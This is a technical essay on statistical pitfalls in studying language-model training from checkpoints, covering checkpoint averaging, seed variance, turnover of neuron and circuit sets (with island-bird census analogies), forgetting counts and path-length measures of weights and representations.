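In one 500-million-parameter comparison, the model with an extra training phase on artificial data scored 2.93 points higher on grammar at step 10,000. Across six checkpoints, however, it averaged 0.28 points lower and was ahead at only two. The average doesn't show that the extra phase did harm either, because the six differences had a standard deviation of 2.02 points. Even if they were independent, their mean would have a standard error of about 0.8.

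Six reversals are close to what chance would produce. If the first phase had no effect on grammar and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the last checkpoint and the six-checkpoint average would have opposite signs about 37% of the time, or in four or five of 12 comparisons. The signs would agree more often than not because the average includes the last checkpoint.

This overlap also makes the downstream result look slightly better than it is. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left step 10,000 out of the average, two of the 12 downstream comparisons changed sign. The learning rate falls during the last 1,000 steps, so the final checkpoint's difference from the others may also reflect a real change in the model. Ten of the 12 averages still showed a gain, and the mean gain stayed positive at every model size.

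### When more runs are needed

Averaging checkpoints from one run cannot remove an error that they all share. If a particular order of the training data happens to help a model with one task, for example, every later checkpoint may benefit. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) separates this effect from evaluation noise with the law of total variance. Writing θ for the trained weights,

Var(score) = E[Var(score | θ)] + Var(E[score | θ]).

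The first term is the variance from measuring the same model repeatedly. The second is the variance between models from different runs, and estimating it requires more runs.

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one of their 3-billion-parameter comparisons with two more seeds. The downstream gain was similar in all three runs (1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points), but results on the noun-list test that Armeni and colleagues used on Pythia were much less consistent. In the first run, the artificial data lowered the loss by 0.073 on average, which looks dependable because it is three times the standard deviation across checkpoints (0.024). However, the data raised the loss by 0.014 in the second run and lowered it by 0.040 in the third. The group therefore bases its claim about retrieval on the wider set of 12 comparisons, in all of which the loss fell.

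Three runs can show that results vary between seeds, but they can't measure that variation well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls three seeds the minimum for splitting variance into its sources. With three normally distributed results, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the observed value. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) compared ten runs, differing only in seed, at the same token counts, so that progress during training wouldn't be counted as variation between runs.

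### What averaging repairs

Averaging the scores of n neighbouring checkpoints divides the variance of independent errors by n. Heineman and colleagues tested averaging in their experiments on choosing training data. When they averaged checkpoint scores for both the small and the large models, the small models ranked two datasets in the same order as the large models 71.3% of the time, up from 68.9%, judged by mean score across 30 tasks.

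Researchers can also average the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and test the resulting model once, which takes less computation than testing each checkpoint. Nishida and colleagues show that the averaged model's score is roughly the average of the separate scores if the checkpoints are close enough together for the score to change almost linearly with the weights. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one version of this method raised the overall score to 48.3% and lowered its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points. The linear approximation is more plausible late in training than during a rapid early change.

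A plot of moving averages can look more precise than it is. Successive averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them, so if the checkpoints' errors are independent, the jumps between averages are 20 times smaller than the jumps between raw scores, but the error in each average is only about 4.5 times smaller (the square root of 20). Averaging over non-overlapping groups of checkpoints avoids this problem.

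Averaged weights tend to have a lower loss than raw ones, so they can also stand in for a model whose learning rate has decayed. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant and averaged the last four checkpoints for testing, while training continued from the latest raw weights. The raw checkpoints fluctuated and predicted text less well than models whose learning rate had decayed, but the averaged ones closely matched those models.

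### What averaging hides

An average of the last n checkpoints, spaced d steps apart, is centred (n − 1)d/2 steps before the latest one. For 20 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, that is a lag of 9,500 steps. The average also spreads a sudden improvement over n checkpoints, so its onset looks later and more gradual. Centring the average on each checkpoint removes the delay, but the improvement still looks gradual.

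Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints reduces noise, but the average lags behind a model that is still improving, and this lag can outweigh the benefit. In *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) averaged checkpoints near the end of training in small language models. The full average predicted text worse than the final checkpoint. A mixture of 40% average and 60% final checkpoint did better than either because it removed some of the noise while lagging less.

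Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints helps to detect changes that last at least as long as the averaging window, but it can hide much shorter ones. If a score drops by 5 points at a single checkpoint and the standard error is 0.5 points, the dip is ten standard errors deep. In a moving average of ten checkpoints, the dip is only 0.5 points deep and is spread over ten successive averages. The standard error falls to 0.16 points, so the dip is now about three standard errors deep. A dip that lasts at least ten checkpoints keeps its full depth in at least one average, and the smaller standard error makes it easier to detect.

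Averaging across checkpoints can hide a large drop, as one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' longer runs shows. At 84 billion tokens, their 3-billion-parameter model with the artificial first phase was within a point of the ordinary model on the grammar benchmark. At 100 billion tokens it scored 64.4% against the ordinary model's 79.9%, even though its downstream average was 1.6 points higher. Averaging the five reported grammar differences would shrink this 15.5-point deficit to about 2.5 points. The run ended at 100 billion tokens, so we can't tell whether the drop was temporary.

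Some measures of noise also treat every drop in score as an error. Wang, Tian and colleagues judged checkpoint averaging by how consistently later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, using a rank correlation in which 1 means steady improvement. On RACE, a reading test, the correlation rose from 0.24 for raw checkpoints to 0.75 for averages of four, then fell to 0.48 for averages of 12. By this measure, smoothing away a real decline counts as an improvement, and the dip below chance that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia would count as instability.

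Researchers can also reduce noise without obscuring when a change happened, by testing each checkpoint on more questions or choosing a different benchmark. Heineman and colleagues found that the benefit of adding questions levelled off on some benchmarks after about 1,000. They also found that a random 300 questions from one science benchmark gave less noisy scores than all of the roughly 30,000 questions in a machine-written benchmark.

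They also replaced pass-or-fail scores with a measure based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8. Like Billa's log-probability criterion, the measure gives a different onset than accuracy does, but it doesn't blend one checkpoint with its neighbours.

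## Counting what is added and removed

Many checkpoint studies measure how much a set changes during training, such as the set of neurons that carry out a task or the set of examples that a model classifies correctly. Members that leave and return between two checkpoints go uncounted, and measurement errors can make a fixed set appear to change.

### Gross and net change

Turnover is the share of a set that differs between two checkpoints. Suppose a circuit has four edges (connections that carry one component's output to another), A, B, C and D, at step 1,000. Edge B drops out at step 1,200 and returns at step 1,700. Edge A drops out for good at step 1,300, and edge E joins at step 1,600. Gross change counts every addition and removal, so it is four. Net change counts only the differences between the circuits at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so it is two, because E has replaced A and B counts as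 unchanged.

With another checkpoint at step 1,500, a researcher would count all four changes, seeing A and B leave in the first half and B and E join in the second. If the measurements are exact, adding checkpoints can raise the total but never lower it.

Studies also use different denominators. One of the four original edges is missing at step 2,000, so 25% of the original set has been removed. The Jaccard index, which many circuit studies report, divides the number of shared members by the number that appear in either set, which here gives 3/5, or 0.6. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction k of their members, the Jaccard index is k/(2 − k).

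### How much a long gap hides

A simple model shows how many changes a gap conceals. Suppose that an absent element appears at rate a per step and a present one disappears at rate b, regardless of its history. The probability q that the element is present then follows

dq/dt = a(1 − q) − bq.

Over time, q approaches a/(a + b), and any difference shrinks in proportion to exp(−(a + b)t). At equilibrium, a share a/(a + b) of elements is present and disappears at rate b, while the remaining b/(a + b) is absent and appears at rate a. The true rate of change per element is therefore 2ab/(a + b).

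Now compare two checkpoints d steps apart, and write x = (a + b)d. The probability that an element is present at the first and absent at the second is

ab/(a + b)² · (1 − exp(−x)),

and the reverse is equally likely. Adding the two and dividing by d gives

measured rate = true rate × (1 − exp(−x))/x.

| x | Share of the true rate that the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 32% |
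| 10 | 10% |

When x is large, an element's state at the second checkpoint is almost independent of its state at the first. The number of differences then stops growing with the gap between checkpoints, so dividing it by a longer gap gives a lower rate.

The model comes from ecology. In *Species Turnover Rates on Islands*, Diamond and May (1977) used it to study how the time between bird censuses affects estimates of how often species colonise an island or die out there. They found that censuses decades apart understated turnover about tenfold.

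Later records from Skokholm, a small island off Wales, show the same pattern. McCollin (2017), in *Turnover Dynamics of Breeding Land Birds on Islands*, counted arrivals and disappearances at five census intervals, grouping them by the size of the population involved. These are the counts for populations of a single breeding pair, with the yearly rates worked out from them:

| Years between censuses | Changes counted | Number of intervals | Changes per interval | Changes per year |
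|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 64 | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 89 | 22 | 4.0 | 1.35 |
| 6 | 43 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 27 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| 24 | 12 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.17 |

The yearly rate is more than 13 times higher with a one-year interval than with a 24-year interval. For intervals of three years or more, the count per interval stays near four, as the model predicts for large x. A rough fit gives a + b as about 0.8 per year, which would mean that even annual censuses recorded only about 70% of the changes. The fit is only a guide because there are very few comparisons at the longest intervals.

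Frequent censuses mostly counted rare species that came and went. Species that arrived at least three times made up more than half of all arrivals. The 12- and 24-year intervals also picked up species that built up or lost large populations, such as the stock dove, which arrived in 1967, reached 62 pairs and was gone by 1984. McCollin concludes that turnover is not confined to rare species, although the annual counts alone might suggest that it is.

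### False turnover

Imperfect detection causes the opposite error. *Turnover and Equilibria in Insular Avifaunas* (Lynch and Johnson, 1974) uses "pseudoturnover" for arrivals and extinctions that exist only because a survey was inadequate. A survey can overlook a resident species or mistake a visitor for a resident. On Southeast Farallon Island, off California, the rock wren was the only land bird known to breed. In June 1969, observers banded 307 land birds there from 50 other species, none of which had ever bred on the islands. A survey that counted these visitors as residents would have recorded dozens of colonisations, then dozens of extinctions once they left.

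If each survey independently misses a resident species with probability m, two surveys will disagree about a given species with probability 2m(1 − m), even if no species arrives or leaves. With m at 5% and 30 resident species on the island, that makes about 2.9 false changes per comparison. This number doesn't depend on the time between surveys, so it adds 2.9 changes per year to annual censuses but only 0.12 per year to censuses 24 years apart.

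Both errors can affect the same set of neurons. Suppose the set makes up 5% of a network, 2% of its members truly leave every 1,000 steps, and measurement error alone makes 16% of members differ between two readings. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would give an estimated turnover of about 18% per 1,000 steps, nine times the true rate. Checkpoints 100,000 steps apart would give about 0.9% per 1,000 steps, less than half the true rate.

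Lynch and Johnson guard against false turnover by counting a species as resident only if it bred on the island, and as extinct only if there is good evidence that it was absent later. Researchers who study networks can check for error more simply by measuring the same checkpoint twice with fresh test material. Any difference between the two measurements is error, and the size of that difference is the noise floor.

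### The neurons behind 169 pieces of Python

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, used such a noise floor to look for representational drift during the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained largely on code. Neuroscientists use the term when the neurons that carry some information change while the animal's behaviour stays the same.

The study covers 169 constructs, which are pieces of Python such as the keyword "for", the function "len" or a list comprehension. For each construct, Wilam compared every neuron's activity when the construct plays its grammatical role and when the same token appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. The construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons with the largest difference, or 7,373 out of 147,456. Two sets of prompts of the same design gave carrier sets that overlapped by 84% at the same checkpoint, so a 16% difference between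 carrier sets is the noise floor.

The 35 pretraining checkpoints run from 4.2 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The first 20 are 1,000 steps apart. From 84 billion tokens on, each has 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before, so the gaps widen from 5,000 to 91,000 steps. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints across the whole run would mix up the stage of training with the width of the gap, so Wilam compared turnover only at similar gaps, after subtracting the noise floor:

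| Gap | Earliest reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 54% (from 4 billion tokens) | 19% (from 80 billion tokens) |
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 40% (from 84 billion tokens) | 30% (near the end) |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 53% (from 84 billion tokens) | 35% (near the end) |

At every gap between checkpoints, the change slowed as training continued but never fell to the noise floor. The model's behaviour became steady much earlier. In 16 constructs, the grammar largely determines what can come next at certain points, such as the colon that must end the first line of a loop. The loss at those points stopped falling within the first 4% of training.

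The model had also come to rely on the later neurons instead of the earlier ones. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the loss at those points by 0.40 nats (the usual unit of loss) more than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more than random removal, which Wilam could not distinguish from no effect. Only 14% of those earlier carriers were still carriers at the end of training.

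#### Neurons that come back

Wilam counted about 18 million cases in which a neuron left a set between neighbouring checkpoints, and in 57% of them the neuron was back in the same set at a later checkpoint. Of the other neurons outside the set at the same time, only 17% later joined. The typical absence lasted 10,000 steps. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's response had fallen by more than it differed between the two prompt sets, so most departures were not just measurement error at the 5% cut-off. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with different members of the pool doing so as training proceeds.

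The 57% figure depends on the checkpoint schedule. Coarser checkpoints would miss many short absences, and a neuron that left near the end of the run had little time to return. The comparison with 17% is more reliable because both groups could appear in the same later checkpoints.

The departures also show how much gross and net change can differ. On average, each of the 169 sets lost 14 times its own membership over the run, but a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints could show a loss of at most one full set. Some of the gross loss is error, since a noise floor of 16% per gap could contribute up to about 5.4 sets' worth of loss over 34 gaps.

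A single pair of rates does not describe these sets well. Wilam also fitted the curve

turnover = c + A(1 − exp(−rD)),

where D is the gap and c the noise floor. This is the two-state model with measurement error added, and r plays the part of a + b. Starting from step 19,000, the fit gives r = 0.038 per 1,000 steps. Since turnover can't exceed 100%, the curve allows at most 3% beyond the noise over the next 1,000 steps, but the measured figure was 19%. A mixture of neurons that flicker in and out and neurons that change slowly would fit better. Part of the flicker may come from the random push of each batch on the weights, because the noise floor covers only the choice of prompts.

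#### Settling dates that came from the schedule

Wilam had expected most sets to stop changing at some point and fixed a rule in advance for dating when they did. The rule compared each checkpoint with a later one trained on 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. A set counted as settled once it kept at least 70% of its members in that comparison and in every later one.

By this rule, 12 constructs appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, at 1.53 trillion tokens, although nothing had happened there. They appeared to settle because, near the end of training, the more distant partners would have come after the last checkpoint. Only the nearest remained, and sets overlap more across shorter gaps. One construct kept 72% of its carriers when compared with a partner at 1.25 times the tokens, but 61% with one at 1.56 times. Under a second version of the rule, which used partners a fixed number of steps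 away, 13 constructs appeared to settle at the checkpoint with the shortest gap late in the run.

Wilam changed the rule to require that both versions agree, that at least two more checkpoints follow the crossing, and that the set stay above the threshold at every available distance, not just the shortest. None of the earlier settling dates met the new rule.

A similar error affected a side branch of training that left the main run at 1.57 trillion tokens with a falling learning rate. The branch covered only about 6% more tokens, so its 24 checkpoints were close together and nearly every set kept more than 70% of its members from the start. All 169 constructs therefore appeared to settle at the first checkpoint. The repaired rule requires at least one checkpoint below the threshold before the crossing, which removed all 169 settling dates.

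The third error came from dividing turnover by the number of steps. There are no 1,000-step gaps after 84 billion tokens, so an early draft divided the turnover over longer gaps by their length to estimate the later rate. It reported a roughly constant rate of change when the change was slowing. The division assumes that turnover grows in proportion to the gap, but near 84 billion tokens, turnover beyond the noise was 19% over 1,000 steps and only 40% over 20,000 to 30,000. Dividing by length gives 19% and about 1.6% per 1,000 steps, a twelvefold difference at almost the same point in training.

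Wilam first tried to fix this with a curve that accounted for the gap between checkpoints but forced turnover to zero at a gap of zero. Two measurements of the same checkpoint differ by 16%, so the curve fit poorly at short gaps and produced a false minimum rate. The final version subtracts this noise and compares checkpoint pairs with similar gaps.

#### Would the rule have found a real settling date?

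A rule strict enough to reject every date might also reject a real one. To check, Wilam added artificial settlings to the measured series at five dates between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The repaired rule found more than 99% of the abrupt ones at every date. It found at least 99.4% of the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion, because those sets were still approaching their final state when the record ended. It found no settling in 338 series to which none had been added.

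The result is therefore strong evidence against abrupt settling at any of the tested dates, but it does not rule out gradual settling that began late. Wilam also repaired the rule after seeing the data and then tested it on the same series, which came from a single training run. Testing the repaired rule on another run would be better.

### Circuit changes added up over fine-tuning

Without a noise floor, totals of this kind are harder to interpret. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic tasks and looked for a circuit at each of 11 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 10. Their method, EAP-IG, estimates how much each edge contributes to the model's answer. They kept the top 5% of edges and defined a change rate,

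Δ = (1/n) Σ c(t)/S₀,

where c(t) is the number of edges that change between checkpoints t and t + 1, S₀ is the number in the initial circuit and n is the number of gaps. They calculated the same rate for nodes, the attention heads and other components that the edges connect. On three tasks, the edge rate was two to three times the node rate, and they concluded that fine-tuning works mainly by changing edges. The number of changes also fell over time, which they read as the circuit converging.

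The change rate is an average per gap between checkpoints, so it depends on how much training a gap contains. The published settings imply about 250 weight updates for the simplest addition and subtraction task, 500 for number sequences and 125 for least common multiples. If the checkpoints divide each run evenly, the gaps are 25, 50 and about 12 updates long, so the rates for different tasks are not directly comparable. Doubling the number of checkpoints would halve the rate if every change were permanent, but would leave the rate the same and double the total number of changes counted if every change were independent noise.

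Checkpoint spacing can also change the measured ratio of edge turnover to node turnover. Suppose edges turn over three times as fast as nodes, with x = 3 for edges and x = 1 for nodes. The checkpoints would then show 32% of the edge changes but 63% of the node changes, so the measured ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 3.

#### Noise and the 5% cut-off

When a fixed cut-off determines which edges belong to a circuit, a tiny change in an edge's estimated contribution can add it to the circuit or remove it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how stable such circuits are when the model doesn't change. They drew 100 random resamples of the test prompts and searched for a circuit with each. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. If two circuits are the same size, that means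 roughly 28% of the edges in one are missing from the other.

That figure can't simply be subtracted from the changes during fine-tuning, because the models and tasks differ. Also, if Wang, Hu and colleagues used the same prompts at every checkpoint, the checkpoints would share much of this error. Still, the figure shows that the noise can be large enough to matter, and it may grow with model size. Méloux and colleagues found less stable circuits in two 1-billion-parameter Llama models than in the much smaller GPT-2. Wang, Hu and colleagues found the highest change rates in the largest of their three models, which could partly reflect the same instability.

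Noise could also produce much of the ratio between edge and node changes. Suppose that a node belongs to the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, and that error removes each edge independently with a probability of 20%. A node with one edge then drops out 20% of the time, but a node with five edges drops out only 0.03% of the time. If 40% of the nodes have one edge and the rest have five, the circuit loses 20% of its edges and 8% of its nodes. The ratio is 2.5, within the range that Wang, Hu and colleagues report, even though the model has learned nothing. Showing that fine-tuning preferentially changes edges would require comparing the reported ratio with the ratio obtained by resampling prompts at a single checkpoint.

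Wang, Hu and colleagues collected data that could help correct the change rates. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts and compared the resulting edges with the original ones. They used this test to show that circuits were more stable in the trained models than in a model with random weights, but they did not use it to correct the rates.

A better scoring method can lower the noise. EAP-IG changes one input into another in stages and averages an edge's influence on the output across them, weighting every stage equally. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each stage by how much the edge's activity changes in it. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG. Prompts with different wording still gave very different circuits for the same task.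 In GPT-2, the circuits from two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement had almost no edges in common, so changing the mix of templates between checkpoints could look like a complete reorganisation of the circuit.

There is some evidence that the changes during fine-tuning are more than noise. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning and picked the five layers whose edges had changed most. They then fine-tuned the original model again with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and made the matrices larger in those five layers. Accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 was 82.7%, against 77.5% when they enlarged the matrices in five random layers. If the edge changes were pure noise, choosing layers by them should not have worked better than choosing at random. However, most of the changes were in the middle layers, where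 larger matrices might help regardless of how the circuits changed. The experiment uses only the net change from start to finish, so its result does not depend on the checkpoints in between.

### Later circuits inside earlier ones

Some sets of neurons look much more stable than OpenCoder's. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject of the sentence and took the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. First, replacing the group's activity with an average had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Second, replacing it with the group's activity from a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number had to move the model at least halfway to the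 other verb.

The model with 1 billion parameters had learned agreement by step 2,000, but the group kept shrinking:

| Step | Neurons in the group | Shared with the previous group | Shared, as a share of the smaller group | Share of the previous group that left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 84% | 87% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 95% | 52% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 100% | 50% |
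| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 95% | 5% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 94% | 29% |

Yao and colleagues divide the overlap by the size of the smaller group, which shows that later groups are largely subsets of earlier ones. The last column uses the same counts to show how much of the earlier group has left. Because the group shrinks between steps 2,000 and 5,000, 87% of the earlier group leaves even though 84% of the later group was already in the earlier one. The group sizes are estimates interpolated between powers of two, so small increases such as the one at step 50,000 may not be real.

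Connections can also change unnoticed when the group of neurons stays stable. At first, two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about the subject to the point where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons had switched to it. In all 11 runs, the set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that components of Pythia's circuits can change while the overall method stays the same.

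The gaps between checkpoints in the table grow from 3,000 to 93,000 steps, and the overlaps measure only the net change across each gap. A neuron could leave the group and return several times between steps 50,000 and 143,000 without affecting them. In one run of the 410-million-parameter model, none of the 12 neurons in the group at step 50,000 was still there at the end. In another, one of 35 was. In additional checkpoints, the changes appeared near steps 83,000 and 123,000, where the loss of these two runs had spiked. In the other eight runs, at least 92% of the neurons in the smaller of the two groups, at step 50,000 or at the end, were also in the larger one.

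Spacing is only one possible reason why these neurons persist while OpenCoder's carriers keep changing. Yao and colleagues select a few dozen neurons by their effect on the model's answer, whereas Wilam selects thousands by how strongly they respond. Wilam found about the same relative turnover with stricter cut-offs, but the smallest set still had 744 neurons and could contain a stable core of 20 or 30. The learning rate also differed, staying constant in OpenCoder's main run but falling during Pythia's. Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs on OpenCoder's side branch, where the learning rate also fell, but the mix of training data changed at the same time. Measuring both kinds of set on the same checkpoints would show how much of the contrast comes from the choice of neurons.

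### Counting forgotten examples

The same problem arises in older research that counts how often a network forgets its training examples. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained networks to classify images and defined a forgetting event as a change from a correct to an incorrect answer between two consecutive weight updates.

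They tested an image only when it came up in a training batch, because testing every image after every update would have taken too much computation. As they point out, this gives a lower bound on the number of forgetting events. If the network gets an image wrong and then right again before the image is next tested, the image counts as remembered throughout, just as edge B in the small circuit counted as unchanged.

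Each test also came just before the update that trained on the image, when the network had gone a full interval without seeing it. Chang and colleagues found that a language model's knowledge of a fact jumps after each exposure and then fades. If image classifiers behave similarly, these tests measured accuracy on each image when it was near its lowest, and tests right after the update would have found fewer errors.

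On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 31.3% of the training images were "unforgettable" in all five runs, meaning the network never got them wrong at a test after first getting them right. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was 91.7%. More frequent tests of the same runs could only lower these shares. Suppose the network, after learning an image, still gets it wrong 1% of the time, at random. It would get the image right in ten tests in a row 90% of the time, but in a hundred only 37%.

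The ranking of images is more reliable than the counts. Forgetting counts from different runs had an average correlation of 0.89. To estimate how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues replaced the real updates with shuffled ones of similar size. Under these updates, the network forgot an image at most twice, and usually not at all. When they gave 20% of the images wrong labels, none of the mislabeled images was unforgettable.

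Later researchers have also recorded when networks forget examples, instead of counting how often. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes one such measure, second-split forgetting time. Researchers train a network on one part of the data, continue training on another part, and record the epoch (one full pass through the data) after which the network has forgotten each original example. Testing once per epoch limits the precision of that date, but a brief lapse and recovery between tests no longer causes an undercount.

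## Measures that add up change along the training path

Researchers can total the change in a training run by counting the members that join or leave a set. They also add up how far a model's weights or internal activity move between checkpoints, and how much each training example or weight contributes to the fall in loss. As checkpoints get closer together, some of these totals approach a fixed value, while others keep growing.

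### Totals that settle and totals that grow

A total taken over checkpoints approaches a fixed value as the checkpoints get closer together if each term shrinks in proportion to the gap. Suppose a researcher measures how fast a model is improving at each checkpoint, multiplies that rate by the number of steps to the next checkpoint, and adds up the products. Halving the spacing gives twice as many products, each about half as large, so the total barely changes. It approaches the integral of the rate, which is the area under the curve of rate against training step.

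The sum of changes between neighboring checkpoints grows with closer spacing if each change shrinks proportionally less than the gap. When the training path keeps changing direction, some of the movement within a long gap cancels out, so halving the gap reduces the distance between neighboring checkpoints by less than half. There are then twice as many distances, and their sum rises. Measurement noise is the extreme case because it adds about the same amount to every difference, however short the gap.

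Training moves in whole steps, so the total stops growing once there is a checkpoint at every step. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and a total computed from them could be many times smaller than the total over every step.

### Why removing a checkpoint cannot lengthen a path

Path length is the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints. For any three successive checkpoints A, B and C, the triangle inequality holds:

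d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Removing B replaces the two distances on the right with the one on the left and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, so the total stays the same or falls. Thinning removes checkpoints one at a time, so a thinned path is never longer than the full one. The length measured from any set of checkpoints is therefore a lower bound on the length over every step.

Tortuosity is path length divided by the straight distance from the first checkpoint to the last. Thinning can't raise it if those two checkpoints are kept. If thinning drops the last checkpoint, the straight distance changes too, and tortuosity can rise or fall.

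The proof applies only to true distances, and some common measures of difference, such as cosine dissimilarity, are not distances. Cosine dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a vector points at 0, 45 and 90 degrees at three successive checkpoints, the dissimilarity between each neighbouring pair is about 0.29, for a total of 0.59. The dissimilarity between the first and last is 1, so dropping the middle checkpoint raises the total from 0.59 to 1. Dropping a checkpoint can also raise the total for squared distances.

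### How much length a schedule misses

The size of the loss depends on how distance grows with the gap. Suppose two checkpoints s steps apart are typically c·s^H apart, where c and H are constants. A run of T steps contains T/s gaps, so its measured length is

L(s) = (T/s) · c·s^H = cT · s^(H−1).

On a smooth path, H is 1 and the measured length does not depend on the spacing s. In a random walk, where every step goes in an independent direction, distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so H is 0.5 and the measured length falls as 1/√s. If a model's apparent movement is only noise, H is 0 and the measured length falls as 1/s.

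If the same H holds for gaps as long as the whole run, the straight distance from start to end is c·T^H, and the tortuosity is (T/s)^(1−H). For a random walk (H = 1/2), that is the square root of the number of gaps. A tortuosity of 10 could therefore come simply from a random walk with 100 gaps between checkpoints.

| Path | H | Length left at ten times the spacing | Tortuosity over 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
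| Straight | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Between straight and random | 0.75 | 56% | 3.2 |
| Random walk | 0.5 | 32% | 10 |
| Noise around a fixed state | 0 | 10% | 100 |

Thinning gives an estimate of H. If keeping every m-th checkpoint changes the length from L(s) to L(ms), then

H = 1 + ln(L(ms)/L(s)) / ln m.

Doubling the checkpoint spacing reduces the measured length of a random walk by 29% and leaves that of a smooth path unchanged. An estimate of this effect applies only to the range of gaps used to produce it, because a path can be smooth over ten steps and erratic over ten thousand. An oscillating weight may not follow either pattern. If it flips between +x and −x at every step, it adds 2x to the length per step when every step is saved, but nothing when checkpoints are an even number of steps apart.

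### OpenCoder's weights move almost like a random walk

Wilam compared the weights of OpenCoder with a random walk, using three matrices from one of the model's 24 layers. After warmup, the learning rate η stayed at 0.0003. An Adam-family optimiser moves each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. D steps would therefore move a weight by about η√D if they were independent and by ηD if they all went the same way.

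Over 1,000 steps, a random walk would cover a distance of about 0.0095 and a straight line would cover 0.3. The three matrices moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as the random walk, or roughly 1/60 to 1/50 of the straight-line distance. Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 0.65 times as far as a random walk early in training and 0.30 times as far late in training. Wilam concludes that successive steps partly cancel, and cancel more as training continues, and calls the movement a confined walk. The weights of the neurons that carried Python constructs moved about as far as those of random neurons in the same layer.

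Early in the run, the ratio was similar at the short and long gaps, so H was close to 0.5. H can't be calculated this way late in the run, because the later checkpoints are too far apart to measure movement over 1,000 steps. If the ratio at the 1,000-step gap had stayed between 0.51 and 0.67, H would have fallen to between about 0.25 and 0.34. The path length summed over 1,000-step gaps would then be 8 to 11 times the length summed over 25,000-step gaps, compared with five times for a free random walk.

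The comparison with a free random walk is approximate because it assumes a typical size for each step, and other layers may behave differently. Even so, a path length for weights like these is hard to interpret without the checkpoint spacing.

### Less direct routes for harder tasks

A network's internal activity can follow a smoother path than its weights, because many changes to the weights hardly affect what the network computes. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) measured the activity's path in small networks and asked whether it depends on the task.

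At each checkpoint, the method runs the same held-out examples through the network and records the activity of one hidden layer. It subtracts the average activity and computes the covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each unit varies and which units vary together. Dividing the matrix by the sum of its diagonal removes the overall scale. The distance between two such matrices, ρ and σ, is the Bures distance:

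d(ρ, σ) = √(2 − 2F), where F = Tr √(√ρ σ √ρ).

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. F is 1 for identical matrices and 0 for matrices whose variation lies in entirely separate directions, so the distance ranges from 0 to about 1.41. If both matrices are diagonal, with entries pᵢ and qᵢ, F is the sum of √(pᵢqᵢ). For example, if two units go from an equal split of the variation to a 90–10 split, F is 0.894 and the distance is 0.46.

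In the main experiment, every input was ten random numbers, and the network had to identify the pattern of plus and minus signs in the first k of them. Krishnagopal calls k the interaction order. The answer depends on a single number at order one, but by order four the network has to combine four numbers to choose among 16 patterns. There were ten runs at each order, each lasting 180 epochs. Each epoch was a single update on all the training data, so recording every epoch captured every step of the path.

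Tortuosity rose with the interaction order. Krishnagopal then recalculated it after thinning the checkpoints, always keeping the first and last:

| Checkpoints kept | Order one | Order two | Order three | Order four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 1.261 | 1.607 | 1.838 | 2.049 |
| Every 2nd | 1.255 | 1.601 | 1.832 | 2.043 |
| Every 5th | 1.222 | 1.563 | 1.792 | 2.000 |
| Every 10th | 1.161 | 1.477 | 1.697 | 1.900 |
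| Every 20th | 1.094 | 1.351 | 1.537 | 1.713 |

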